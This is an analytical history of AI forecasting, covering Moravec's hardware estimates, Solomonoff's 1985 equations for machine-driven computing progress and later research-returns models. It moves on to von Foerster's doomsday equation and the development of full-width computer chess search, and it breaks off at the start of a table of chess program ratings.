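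Moravec also thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. In 1998 a supercomputer was within a factor of a hundred of his new target for computing power, but he saw no reason for anyone to spend $20 million on an artificial human when real humans were plentiful and cheap.

The move from 1986 to the 2020s thus reflected a correction, a larger estimate of the brain's computing power, and a cut in the target price from a million dollars to $1,000. *AI's Sudden Boil* gives 1,000 MIPS as the power of machines costing a few thousand dollars in 2000. At $2,500 each, a million dollars would buy 400 of them, or 400,000 MIPS. That meets the lower version of the 1976 target, so the original price forecast was about 14 years too early. Moravec believed that computing power was now doubling every year. At that rate, the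 larger brain estimate adds eight years and the lower price adds another ten, which gives 2018.

The 1998 hardware forecast was fairly accurate. In 2022 Nvidia began selling the RTX 4090 graphics card for $1,599. It can do about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, or 80 million MIPS if each operation counts as one instruction.

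## Solomonoff's 1985 equations for computing progress driven by machines

Moravec's price forecasts assumed that people would keep making computers cheaper at a steady rate. In a 1985 article, Ray Solomonoff wrote equations for how that rate would change once machines could do part of the research, a feedback that Good had described only in words. Hall (2013), in *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, called the equations arguably the first formal mathematical model of what people now call the technological singularity.

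Solomonoff came to the subject as a theorist. His widow, Grace Solomonoff, writes in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026) that he was already looking for a general technique to solve all problems when he was about sixteen. In 1960 he published algorithmic probability, a method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. He worked outside universities for most of his life, and from 1970 he worked through a one-man company called Oxbridge Research.

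### The seven milestones

Solomonoff divided the progress of AI into seven milestones. Only the first had happened when he wrote.

| Milestone | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth workshop | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years from 1985, more likely 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
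| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it has read | perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| E | A machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in the fields it was designed for | a few years after C and D |
| F | Machines with about the capacity of the whole computer science community | not much more than 10 years after E |
| G | Machines with many times that capacity | about 11 years from the starting point of his equations |

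If "a few years" means three, and the theory arrives within the range he thought more likely, milestone E falls between 1995 and 2023.

Solomonoff called milestone B the most critical bottleneck. It was a theory that had to explain how a machine learns, how it invents and tests new concepts, and how it stores information in a form that helps with later problems. It also had to cover the kinds of thinking people call creative or insightful. He thought too few researchers were working on it, and complained that the commercial success of expert systems had drawn many bright graduate students into industrial applications. He listed his own research among the promising work, so he was not a neutral judge of its importance.

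Earlier programs had shown how hard milestone C would be. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko had done well in several subjects, but he couldn't get it to devise good heuristics for itself. For milestone D, Solomonoff thought the machine would have to learn English as a child does, starting with simple sentences, because a word's meaning varies with context in too many ways for anyone to program them all. Turing had proposed his child machine for much the same reason.

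Solomonoff acknowledged that Japan's fifth-generation project, with its many expert systems, might produce something superficially like milestone E without any general theory. But expert systems imitate conscious reasoning, and he suspected that people do many of the more interesting things unconsciously. He expected the approach to be seriously limited if unconscious thought works differently from conscious reasoning.

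Hall thought people would build working AI by trial and improvement before anyone had a proper theory of it, just as engineers had built steam engines for a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the principles of thermodynamics. His prediction was closer to what happened with milestone D. Large language models can read almost any English text, and their builders achieved this mainly by experiment, using very large amounts of computing power.

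### The two equations

The equations start once machines can do useful computer science. They have four symbols:

- c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together. It equals 1 at the start.
- x is the amount of computing power that a dollar buys. It also equals 1 at the start.
- R is the rate of spending on machines that do computer science. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. If R is 0.1, it buys a tenth of that.
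- A is a constant that sets how fast the community makes computing cheaper.

The first equation is for the growth of the community:

dc/dt = Rx

The left side, the rate at which c grows, equals the money spent each year multiplied by the computing power each dollar buys. Only the price of hardware matters, because Solomonoff expected training to be expensive for the first intelligent machine and very cheap for the rest, whose owners could copy the first machine's memory. In the equation, the number of people is constant and no machine wears out.

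The second equation is for the price of computing:

d ln x/dt = Ac

The left side is the percentage rate at which x grows, which is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff assumed that computing costs halve every four years when people do all the work. With c = 1, x must then double every four years, so A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733. If machines double the size of the community, costs halve every two years.

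The two equations feed each other. Cheaper computing adds more machines to the community, and a larger community makes computing cheaper faster. To combine them, first write the second equation as dx/dt = Acx and multiply both sides by R:

R dx/dt = Ac × Rx

By the first equation, Rx is the same as dc/dt, so:

R dx/dt = Ac dc/dt

The right side is the rate of change of Ac²/2. Rx and Ac²/2 therefore always grow by the same amount. Since x and c both start at 1:

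R(x − 1) = A(c² − 1)/2

Solving this for Rx and putting the result into the first equation gives Solomonoff's combined equation:

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

At the start c² − 1 is zero, and the community grows only by what the budget buys at the starting price. Later the squared term dominates, so a community twice as large grows four times as fast, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one doubling takes a year, the next takes six months, then three months, and so on. These times add up to two years, at which point c becomes infinite. In ordinary exponential growth, a community twice as large grows only twice as fast, so each doubling takes the same time and c never becomes infinite.

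### The time to infinity

How long this takes depends on the budget. When R is greater than A/2, or about 0.087, the time T from the start to the infinity point is:

T = 2 arctan(s)/(As), where s = √(2R/A − 1)

For smaller budgets it is:

T = ln[(1 + m)/(1 − m)]/(Am), where m = √(1 − 2R/A)

Solomonoff's article gives three values of T but no formula. His values are all slightly too high:

| R | T in the 1985 article (years) | T by exact integration (years) |
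|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, repeated the 1985 figures. Solomonoff did not describe his method, but he may have solved the equation by computer in small steps. The simplest way to do this uses the growth rate at the start of each step, which is always a little too low when growth is speeding up. With steps of about a hundredth of a year, the answers come out roughly a tenth of a year late, and slightly later for small budgets, as Solomonoff's do. The error does not affect his argument.

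The budget has little effect on the date. Cutting it a hundredfold, from R = 1 to R = 0.01, makes the wait less than five times as long. For very small budgets, each further tenfold cut adds about 13.3 years, the time ordinary progress takes to make computing ten times cheaper.

Unlike Good's argument, the equations also don't require any machine to be cleverer than a person. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) distinguished Good's intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster processors speed up the machines that design processors. He credited the speed explosion to Solomonoff and mentioned in a footnote that Solomonoff also discussed a "population explosion" of artificial researchers. The equations are closer to the population explosion, because a machine bought in the first year keeps contributing the same amount forever, and the community grows only because its sponsors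 keep buying more capacity.

Progress speeds up in Solomonoff's version only if there is a budget, R. If R is zero, c stays at 1 and costs keep halving every four years. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version of the speed explosion by Eliezer Yudkowsky that has no budget. In it, machines at the human level double computing speed in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, reaching the limit after four years.

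### Ten thousand brains for $100 million

To put dates on the equations, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of one human brain might cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand of these machines would then cost $100 billion. He estimated that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were behind progress in computer science, so ten thousand was a generous allowance.

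If costs halve every four years, they halve ten times in forty years and fall by a factor of 1,024, which he rounded to 1,000:

$100,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = $100,000,000

The equations therefore start in 2025. Solomonoff assumed that $10 million would be spent each year from then on, a tenth of the price of the whole artificial community. This makes R 0.1 and puts the infinity point about 11 years later, in 2036.

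| Years after the start | Size of the community | Computing power per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5.3 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 9.8 | 10 | 87 |
| 10.9 | 100 | 8,700 |
| 11.0 | infinite | infinite |

Change is gradual in the first half of this period. After 5.3 years the machines have as much capacity as the people, which is milestone F, and computing is 3.6 times cheaper than at the start. People alone would have made it 2.5 times cheaper. The community takes another four and a half years to reach ten times its original size, and about one more year to reach a hundred times. The period ends six weeks later.

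In *Algorithmic Probability and Friends*, Dowe (2013) loosely described the infinity point as the time when machines are as smart as humans, and placed it perhaps between milestones E and F. In Solomonoff's example, the infinity point comes well after F. Sandberg takes the equations to start when machines first reach near-human intelligence, which is milestone E.

The date of 2025 comes entirely from the price of hardware. The example takes for granted that somebody will have the theory by then, and the software built on it. Solomonoff didn't work out what would happen if they came earlier or later, but his figures are enough to do so. Suppose that the budget stays at $10 million a year and that costs halve every four years until machines can do computer science:

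| Software ready | Price of 10,000 machines | R | Years to infinity | Infinity point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $3.1 billion | 0.003 | 27.4 | 2032 |
| 2025 | $100 million | 0.1 | 11.0 | 2036 |
| 2045 | $3.1 million | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2048 |

Getting the software twenty years early brings the change forward by less than four years, because the machines needed to run it are still too expensive. If the software comes twenty years late, the change is delayed by about twelve years and is much more sudden, since a single year's budget then buys more than three times the capacity of the human community. By Solomonoff's numbers, therefore, theory is the main limit on progress only if it arrives late. Before about 2025, hardware matters more, unless somebody spends far more than $10 million a year.

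This may explain why later writers grouped him with Moravec. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) lists Moravec, Solomonoff and the novelist Vernor Vinge as having presented versions of the argument that hardware more powerful than a brain will become cheap within a few decades, and that the software will probably follow within two decades of that. That is close to Moravec's view. Solomonoff also expected hardware to become cheap, but he estimated when the theory would arrive from how long researchers might need to find it, and nowhere made that date depend on the price of computers.

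Solomonoff's price for hardware equivalent to a brain was probably much too low. In 1986, $10 million bought at most a twentieth of the computing power in Moravec's lowest estimate for the brain. If Moravec was right, the hardware would have cost at least $200 million. Its price would then have to halve four or five more times, so the equations would not begin to apply until the early 2040s.

### Solomonoff's doubts about the infinity

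Solomonoff did not expect anyone to build an infinitely powerful computer. He wrote that an infinity like this one in science usually means that the equations stop being valid somewhere before it. He thought the weakest part was the assumption that costs would keep falling exponentially. Costs had fallen this way only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors, integrated circuits and large-scale integration. He foresaw several more, enough for "several more orders of magnitude". Beyond those, he admitted, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

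Sandberg made a similar point by comparing growth models to theories of gravity. Physicists use Newton's and Einstein's theories even though both contain infinities, which they treat as a sign of where the theories stop applying. He thought a growth model should likewise be judged by how well it fits ordinary growth in the past and present.

Hall raised a different difficulty while explaining the infinity. He imagined technical progress as a series of equal-sized problems, each of which, once solved, doubles the computing power that a fixed sum buys. Spending that sum after every problem doubles the number of artificial researchers and halves the time they need for the next one. But because the intervals keep halving, the researchers' sponsors must pay the same sum infinitely often in a finite time. This is a fair objection to the series, but not to Solomonoff's equations, where spending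 per year stays constant. In his example, total spending up to the infinity point is only about $110 million, but the computing power it buys in the final weeks is impossible.

Solomonoff therefore conceded that "Infinity is a bit high", but he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years, which would be enough for milestone G. To illustrate this, he listed the main scientific and technical advances of the previous hundred years, including relativity, quantum mechanics, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers, and asked readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year.

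Even a hundredfold increase is not a cautious forecast. The equations reach it only six weeks before the infinity point, where they break down, and by then a dollar has to buy 8,700 times as much computing as in 2025. Combined with the thousandfold improvement between 1985 and 2025, that makes nearly nine millionfold in 51 years, or about seven orders of magnitude. Unless the technologies Solomonoff could see in 1985 were capable of that much improvement, the fallback claim rests on the same faith as the infinity. A tenfold increase needs computing only 87 times cheaper than in 2025, and it comes more than a year before the infinity point.

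Solomonoff published two afterthoughts to the article, with opposite implications. In the first, he said his price for a brain might have been too low by a factor of 3 to 10. If the price halves every four years, the equations would start to apply 6 to 13 years later.

The second was that he had probably overestimated the size of machine needed to match the computer science community, by at least the same factor and perhaps much more. Two scientists who work separately get about twice as much done as one, and two who communicate well get far more done. But they still have to put everything into words, and neither has much access to ideas the other has not yet expressed. The parts of a single large machine could share everything they contain very quickly and in full detail. Solomonoff therefore concluded that a machine with n times the capacity would be much more than n times as productive.

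He gave no evidence for the second correction, which changes the argument more than the first. In the equations, a hundred brains' worth of hardware does the work of a hundred scientists. If a single machine of that size does the work of thousands, adding hardware directly increases intelligence, which is much closer to what Good had claimed. But large parallel computers lose time when their processors exchange data, so a machine n times as large could just as well be less than n times as productive.

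By 2006 Solomonoff no longer thought that the necessary theory was missing. That year he gave a lecture for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, and his summary of it in *Abstracts of Selected Publications* says that researchers understood machine learning well enough for AI to begin speeding up the fall in computing costs. He wrote that he would be much surprised if the singularity took as long as 20 years. He also gave the halving time for computing costs as 18 months instead of four years. With that figure and R = 0.1, his equations reach infinity in 5.6 years instead of 11.

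## Which assumptions produce the infinity, and how they have held up

The steady fall in computing costs that Solomonoff doubted rests on two assumptions in his second equation. A community twice as large makes progress twice as fast, and each halving of the cost is no harder than the one before. Economists who study research usually let both vary, which adds two exponents to the equation:

d ln x/dt = A c^λ x^(−β)

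Here c is still the size of the community and x the computing power that a dollar buys. The exponent λ measures how strongly the rate of progress depends on the size of the community. If λ is 1, doubling the community doubles the rate. If it is 0.5, perhaps because people duplicate each other's work, the community has to quadruple to double the rate. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as x grows. If β is 1, each doubling of x halves the rate of progress for a community of a given size. Solomonoff's equation has λ = 1 and β = 0.

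To see which values lead to infinity, divide the new equation by his first one, dc/dt = Rx. This removes time and leaves a relation between x and c:

dx/dc = (A/R) c^λ x^(−β)

Once the community is large, x grows in proportion to c^p, where

p = (1 + λ)/(1 + β)

The community's growth per year is Rx, so it is also proportional to c^p. If p is greater than 1, the doubling times add up to a finite total, as in Solomonoff's version, where p is 2. If p is 1, growth is exponential, and if p is less than 1, growth is slower than exponential. So the community becomes infinite in finite time only if λ is greater than β. With a constant budget, R and A affect when this happens but not whether it happens.

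### Returns to research on computer chips

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a trend known as Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that sustaining this pace had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing the research spending of chip companies and equipment makers around the world by the wages of highly educated workers.

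In the 2017 version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues estimated that research effort grew by about 7 per cent a year and chip density by 35 per cent. They assumed that λ is 1, which makes β 7/35, or 0.2. A lower λ would lower β in the same proportion, so λ would still be about five times β. β ranges from 0.14 to 0.22 under other ways of counting the industry's research.

Solomonoff was therefore wrong to assume that progress does not get harder, but the measured increase in difficulty is too small to remove the infinity. The table applies different values of β to his example, with R = 0.1 and λ = 1. The last row uses Bloom and colleagues' estimate for productivity in the whole American economy.

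| β | Years to a tenfold community | Years to a hundredfold community | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Solomonoff) | 9.8 | 10.9 | 11.0 |
| 0.2 (chips) | 11.5 | 14.0 | 14.6 |
| 1 (equal to λ) | 18.5 | 36 | never |
| 3.4 (whole economy) | 35 | 154 | never |

Even a small β makes a big difference over the forty years before the machines start work. Solomonoff expected people to make computing a thousand times cheaper in that time. With β = 0.2, a community that never grew would make it only about 77 times cheaper. Chip makers kept up the pace by spending more and more on research.

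The chip estimate has a limitation that favours Solomonoff. It uses research spending, which pays for laboratories and equipment as well as people, whereas his artificial scientists add only thought. Suppose that 1 per cent more thought adds s per cent to total research effort. If the equipment stays fixed, the effective λ is s instead of 1, and infinity requires s to be greater than 0.2. That may well be true of chip research, but Bloom and colleagues did not measure s. They also measured transistor density, while Solomonoff's x depends on price.

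### Returns to research on AI software

Machines can also improve AI by finding better algorithms, which make existing computers do more work. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated the ratio λ/β for three fields of AI, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 per cent interval lies entirely above 1 only for language models.

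Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, averaged these results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They assumed that AI does all the research and that every software improvement enlarges the whole AI workforce in proportion. Solomonoff's machines, by contrast, do not improve after they are bought. The condition for infinity is still λ > β.

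With these values, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as it was initially. But in the same series efficiency becomes infinite after about 19 months, so the tenfold speed-up comes shortly before the infinity, as Solomonoff's hundredfold community does. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the models fail in the limit, and that economists have tested them only against growth of a few per cent a year.

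A λ greater than β also doesn't mean that infinity is close. If hardware research had these same returns, Solomonoff's example would take about 43 years to reach infinity instead of 11.

AI researchers also need computers for their experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimated that experimental computing accounts for about two thirds of the research input at leading laboratories. If the number of artificial researchers grows while the computing for experiments stays fixed, the effective returns fall to a third of what they would otherwise be, and the central estimates drop to between 0.4 and 0.6, too low for an explosion.

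That calculation still allows extra researchers to make up for some of the missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, considered the case where extra researchers can do this only to a limited extent. The fixed supply of computing then limits the researchers' combined effort, however many there are. Progress can then reach infinity only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier, and in that case human researchers could reach it without any machines. In Solomonoff's model β is zero, so a fixed supply of experiments would bring back ordinary exponential progress.

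Whether experiments are such a severe limit is still unknown. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results for large systems from very small ones, and better methods might make such predictions possible more often. But small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale.

The argument is more complicated if the machines become more capable as well as more numerous. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives one condition for the returns from efficiency and another for the returns from capability, and both must hold for an explosion to occur. Solomonoff's equations include only total capacity, so they cannot represent a large population of researchers who are not clever enough to solve the next problem.

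### A ceiling on computing power

Whatever the values of λ and β, physical limits must eventually stop x from growing. In Solomonoff's example, hundredfold growth of the community requires x to rise about 8,700-fold. Suppose instead that x stops at 100. His original relation between the two quantities, R(x − 1) = A(c² − 1)/2, gives the size of the community at that point:

c = √(1 + 2 × 0.1 × 99/0.1733) ≈ 10.7

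From then on a dollar always buys the same amount of computing, so the community grows by Rx = 0.1 × 100, or 10 a year. Growth is now linear, not exponential. The table shows the results for other ceilings.

| Ceiling on x | Years to reach it | Community at that point | Growth per year after that | Years to a hundredfold community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.6 | 3.4 | 1 | 104 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 10.7 | 10 | 19 |
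| 1,000 | 10.7 | 34 | 100 | 11.3 |
| none | – | – | – | 10.9 |

This makes Solomonoff's more modest prediction look more plausible than his infinity. A ceiling of 1,000 barely delays the hundredfold community, and a ceiling of 100 delays it by about eight years, because his sponsors can keep buying machines after prices stop falling. But with a ceiling of 10, they need more than a century to build it. The prediction therefore depends on whether computing can still become roughly a hundred times cheaper after machines take up the research.

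### Factories and delays

The model also leaves out the time it takes to build hardware. A discovery lowers prices immediately, and the cheaper machines start their own research at once. Chan and colleagues point out that companies can deploy better software almost immediately, but hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

Adding a delay removes the infinity. Suppose that research takes three years to affect prices:

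d ln x/dt = A c(t − 3)

At any moment, research that people and machines have already done determines prices for the next three years. A finite amount of research can make computing only finitely cheaper, so the budget buys a finite number of machines in that time. The same is true of each later three-year period, and the argument works for any fixed delay, even a day. Growth can still be very rapid with the delay. In Solomonoff's example, with c = 1 before the start, the community grows a hundredfold in just under 16 years.

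The delay matters most if the software arrives when computers are already plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading AI company's computers could do the work of at least two million top researchers, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems. Solomonoff put the whole human community at 10,000, so c would jump to about 200 on the first day. Under his equation, the price of computing would then halve every week, but a factory for the first new design would take much longer than that to build.

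Software research also has delays. The largest training runs can take three months or more, and some problems can't be solved until others are. Ho and Whitfill criticised the standard model for having no limit on how much research can proceed in parallel. Given enough researchers, the model produces unlimited progress almost at once, before a single experiment could finish.

### The price of computing since 1985

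Solomonoff assumed that ordinary progress would be slower than it was. If the cost of computing halves every four years, computing becomes about 500 times cheaper in 36 years. But at peak speed, Nvidia's RTX 4090 card of 2022 provided about 25 million times as much computing per dollar as the Connection Machine did in 1986, even at the lowest price assumed for that machine, so the cost halved about every 18 months. Even if a complete computer containing the card cost ten times as much as the card alone, the halving time would be only about 20 months.

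Solomonoff's equations start when hardware equivalent to one brain costs $10,000. By Moravec's lowest estimate, such hardware cost at least $200 million in 1986. If the price halves every 18 months, it reaches $10,000 in about 2007. Moravec's 1998 estimate of the brain's computing power is 250 times larger, which moves the date to about 2019. Solomonoff had expected 2025, so faster progress more than made up for his low estimate of the starting price.

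Machines did not take over computer science on either date. Chan and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic showing that AI, with only high-level human supervision, completed 1 per cent of the company's research and development in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August. The long wait fits Solomonoff's view that the main bottleneck was knowing how to make a machine solve problems. But the wait doesn't show that hardware had stopped mattering, because $10,000 is the price of a machine to run a finished program, and developing that program can take far more computing.

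### Von Foerster's population equation

A much earlier equation with the same kind of infinity has now passed its date. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, proposed that human population grows faster per head as it gets larger, because people who communicate can cooperate against nature. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

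N is the number of people and t is the year. N grows at a rate almost exactly proportional to N², just as Solomonoff's community eventually grows at a rate proportional to c². Each doubling of the population therefore takes about half the time left before the infinity, which falls on 13 November 2026.

The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). The fit gave a date with a margin of 5.5 years either way.

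The equation passed Sandberg's test of fitting ordinary growth, with a typical error of about 7 per cent over nearly two thousand years. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) found that its predictions matched the real population until the 1990s. But for the start of 2026 it predicted more than 200 billion people, when there were a little over 8 billion. Larger populations had stopped growing faster per head, as people had fewer children.

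Even the long fit may have been less impressive than it looked. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko used data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth of this kind began only around 1700. The curve from then on would reach infinity in 2030.

Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to limit population growth by keeping the average family to just over two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday and expected some such limit to intervene. Solomonoff also distrusted his own infinity, but he had less evidence for the growth before it. Von Foerster was extrapolating from a long record of population growth, whereas no machine had yet done the research on which Solomonoff's feedback depended.

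### Vinge's singularity without equations

The American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote about a technological "singularity" at about the same time as Solomonoff, but he meant a limit to prediction. In a column for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he argued that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history beyond that point would be as impenetrable to them as the centre of a black hole. In his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), travellers who skip over a period of accelerating progress find that the rest of humanity has disappeared, and they cannot establish what happened.

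Vinge gave no equations for this acceleration, and his argument does not need an infinity. If a machine much cleverer than any person is enough to make the future unpredictable, it doesn't matter whether λ is greater than β, or whether computing power later reaches a ceiling. The measurements of research returns therefore cannot be used to refute his claim or to estimate when it would come true.

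## Computer chess as a test of speed against knowledge

Solomonoff had to assume how much progress extra computing would bring, but chess programmers could measure it by running the same program on a faster machine and counting how many more games it won. Their results are the best evidence from before 1988 on whether speed can replace knowledge.

Chess players measure strength by rating. In the system that Arpad Elo designed for the United States Chess Federation, a player rated D points above an opponent should on average score this share of the points, with a draw counting as half:

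1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76 per cent, and one rated 400 points above is expected to score about 91 per cent. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives 2200 as the usual threshold for a master and 2500 for a grandmaster. Below master, the American federation has experts (from 2000) and classes A (from 1800), B (from 1600) and C (from 1400).

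### How alpha-beta pruning works

Programmers call the method of scoring the end positions and working backwards "minimax", because the program tries to maximise the score and its opponent tries to minimise it. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, illustrates it with a small tree in which the program moves, the opponent replies and the program moves again, with two choices each time:

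| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Scores the program can then reach |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 5 or 4 |
| A | A2 | 6 or 1 |
| B | B1 | 9 or 7 |
| B | B2 | 3 or 2 |

The program examines move A first. After A1 it would choose the position worth 5. After A2 it first finds a position worth 6 and can skip the remaining one, because A2 is then worth at least 6 to the program, so the opponent will prefer A1. Move A is therefore worth 5. B1 is worth 9 and B2 only 3, so the opponent would answer B with B2, and the program plays A.

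Skipping positions in this way is called alpha-beta pruning. Alpha is the score the program can already guarantee itself, and beta is the highest score the opponent has to allow it. A line of play that falls outside these bounds cannot change the decision, so the program always finds a move as good as minimax would. Marsland reports that the idea probably originated with John McCarthy and his group at MIT.

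The saving depends on the order in which the program looks at the moves. Here it scored seven of the eight end positions. If it had tried B2 before B1, it would have seen that B was worth at most 3, less than the 5 it could get from A, and it would have skipped B1 altogether. It would then have scored only five positions. With W moves in every position and a depth of D plies, the smallest possible number is:

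W^(D/2 rounded up) + W^(D/2 rounded down) − 1

For the small tree this is 2² + 2¹ − 1 = 5. The number is much lower than W^D because one good reply is enough to show that a move is bad. The program has to consider all of one side's moves but only one reply to each, so the tree branches fully only at every other ply.

A chess position offers about 35 moves on average:

| Depth in plies | End positions without pruning | With pruning and perfect ordering | Saving |
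|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 | 600 times |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 | 21,000 times |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3 million | 750,000 times |

Searching two plies deeper multiplies the work by 35, so each additional ply multiplies it by the square root of 35. The effective branching factor therefore falls from 35 to about 5.9.

Perfect ordering would require knowing the best move in advance, but programs can come close to it. They try captures first, and then moves that have just refuted similar lines. They also search to one ply, then two, then three, and use each search to order the moves for the next. They keep a table of positions already examined, so they don't have to analyse a position again when different moves lead to it. In Marsland's measurements, programs using all these methods came near the theoretical minimum at odd depths.

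At eight plies, the saving is nearly as large as the millionfold increase in power that Moravec wanted in 1976. The programs that people called brute force relied heavily on a clever algorithm. But the algorithm contains no knowledge of chess, and it works for any game in which two players take turns and can both see the whole position.

### Why Slate and Atkin gave up plausible moves

In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, divided chess programs into two types, a distinction that chess programmers used to follow. Type A programs use full-width search, which examines every move, and type B programs use selective search, which examines only the promising ones. Because each position has about 35 moves, type B looked like the obvious choice. It is also closer to how people play.

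Chess 3.6, written at Northwestern University by David Slate and Larry Atkin, won the third American computer chess championship in 1972. Its predecessors had won the first two in 1970 and 1971. Chess 3.6 was a type B program. Its plausible-move generator scored each legal move with the same simple function that the program applied to positions at the end of the search, and passed only the best few moves on for deeper search.

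A function that evaluates a single position does not account for the moves that follow. If a player gives up a queen to force checkmate three moves later, the position immediately after the sacrifice scores very badly, so the generator discards the move. Slate and Atkin considered losing a key move early in the tree the main design problem of selective search. Even a good generator makes such mistakes often, because the errors accumulate. If it keeps the right move 95 per cent of the time, it will keep all the moves of a three-move combination only 86 per cent of the time.

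The Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)* quotes David Slate and Larry Atkin on Chess 3.6, which they thought played "low class C chess". They found it hard even to locate the evaluation function in the program listing. In 1973 they decided to start again, and the result was Chess 4.0. A suggestion from Peter Frey, a colleague at Northwestern, led them to replace selective search with full-width search, which they called "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm".

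James Gillogly's *The technology chess program* (1972) provided a precedent. His program, Tech, examined every move and judged the positions at the end of its search only by counting pieces. It used a little positional knowledge to choose between moves that scored equally. Gillogly proposed it as a benchmark because a program this simple would improve mainly as computers did.

Chess 4.0 used more chess knowledge than Tech, including a library of 5,000 opening positions and a separate set of routines for evaluating positions. Slate and Atkin had stopped using chess knowledge to choose which moves to search and instead used it to score the positions where the search ended. A scoring error could still lead the program to choose a bad move, but could no longer cause it to skip a legal move within its search depth.

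Full-width programs also searched selectively beyond that depth. If a search stopped just after the program's queen took a pawn, it might miss a reply that captured the queen. Programs therefore kept examining captures, and sometimes checks, until the position was quiet.

### From class B to master

Chess 4.0 won the 1973 computer championship a few months after the rewrite. In January 1974 it tied for third place in a tournament with 50 people and performed at a rating of 1736 (Wall, 2020, *CHESS x.x Chess Program*).

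Two years later, its successor provided an unplanned test of the effect of computing power. As Frey recounts in *CHESS 4.5*, Slate and Atkin ran a program that had competed in 1975, unchanged, on a more powerful Control Data computer. It won all five of its games in the class B section of a Californian tournament, against people rated between 1693 and 1784. One opponent called it the "strongest 1572 player that he had ever seen". If its old rating of 1572 had been accurate, the chance of five wins would have been about 1 in 600 at best. But that rating may have been too low, given how well Chess 4.0 had done in 1974, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from the new machine.

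The program then moved to a still faster computer, the Cyber 176. In February 1977 it won the Minnesota Open against experts and class A players. That September it beat the grandmaster Michael Stean, rated 2485, in a speed game. Stean had five minutes for the whole game, and the program averaged seven seconds a move. Frey took the evidence to suggest that full-width programs did better against people at speed chess than in ordinary tournaments. With less time, a program searches less deeply, but people's play seems to suffer even more.

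David Levy, a Scottish International Master, bet McCarthy and others in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. In April 1977 he won a game against Chess 4.5 by exploiting its inability to plan far ahead. In 1978 he won the deciding match against Chess 4.7, though he lost one game. Regan (2017), in *Chess and Informatics*, counts that loss as the first game a computer won against a master, evidently leaving out speed chess and exhibitions.

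In December 1978 Chess 4.7, which examined about 3,600 positions a second, lost to Belle, a machine that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories had built with special circuits for chess. Belle then examined about 5,000 positions a second, too small a lead to explain the result, and both programs made serious blunders. But Thompson and Condon could keep adding circuits. By the early 1980s Belle examined about 160,000 positions a second and searched eight full plies, and in 1983 it earned a prize for reaching a master's rating.

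Robert Hyatt's Cray Blitz began as a selective program. He and his colleagues found that the time saved was often not worth the risk of missing a move, and they switched to full-width search when they got access to a Cray supercomputer. Cray Blitz won the world computer championship in 1983. Hitech, built by Hans Berliner's group at Carnegie Mellon University, used custom chips to generate moves and was the first machine with a recognised rating above 2400.

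Such ratings rested on few games, so Regan estimated them from the quality of the moves. He had Rybka 3, a much stronger modern engine, judge each move, then worked out what rating a person who played that well would have.

| Program | Positions per second | Rating at the time | Regan's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
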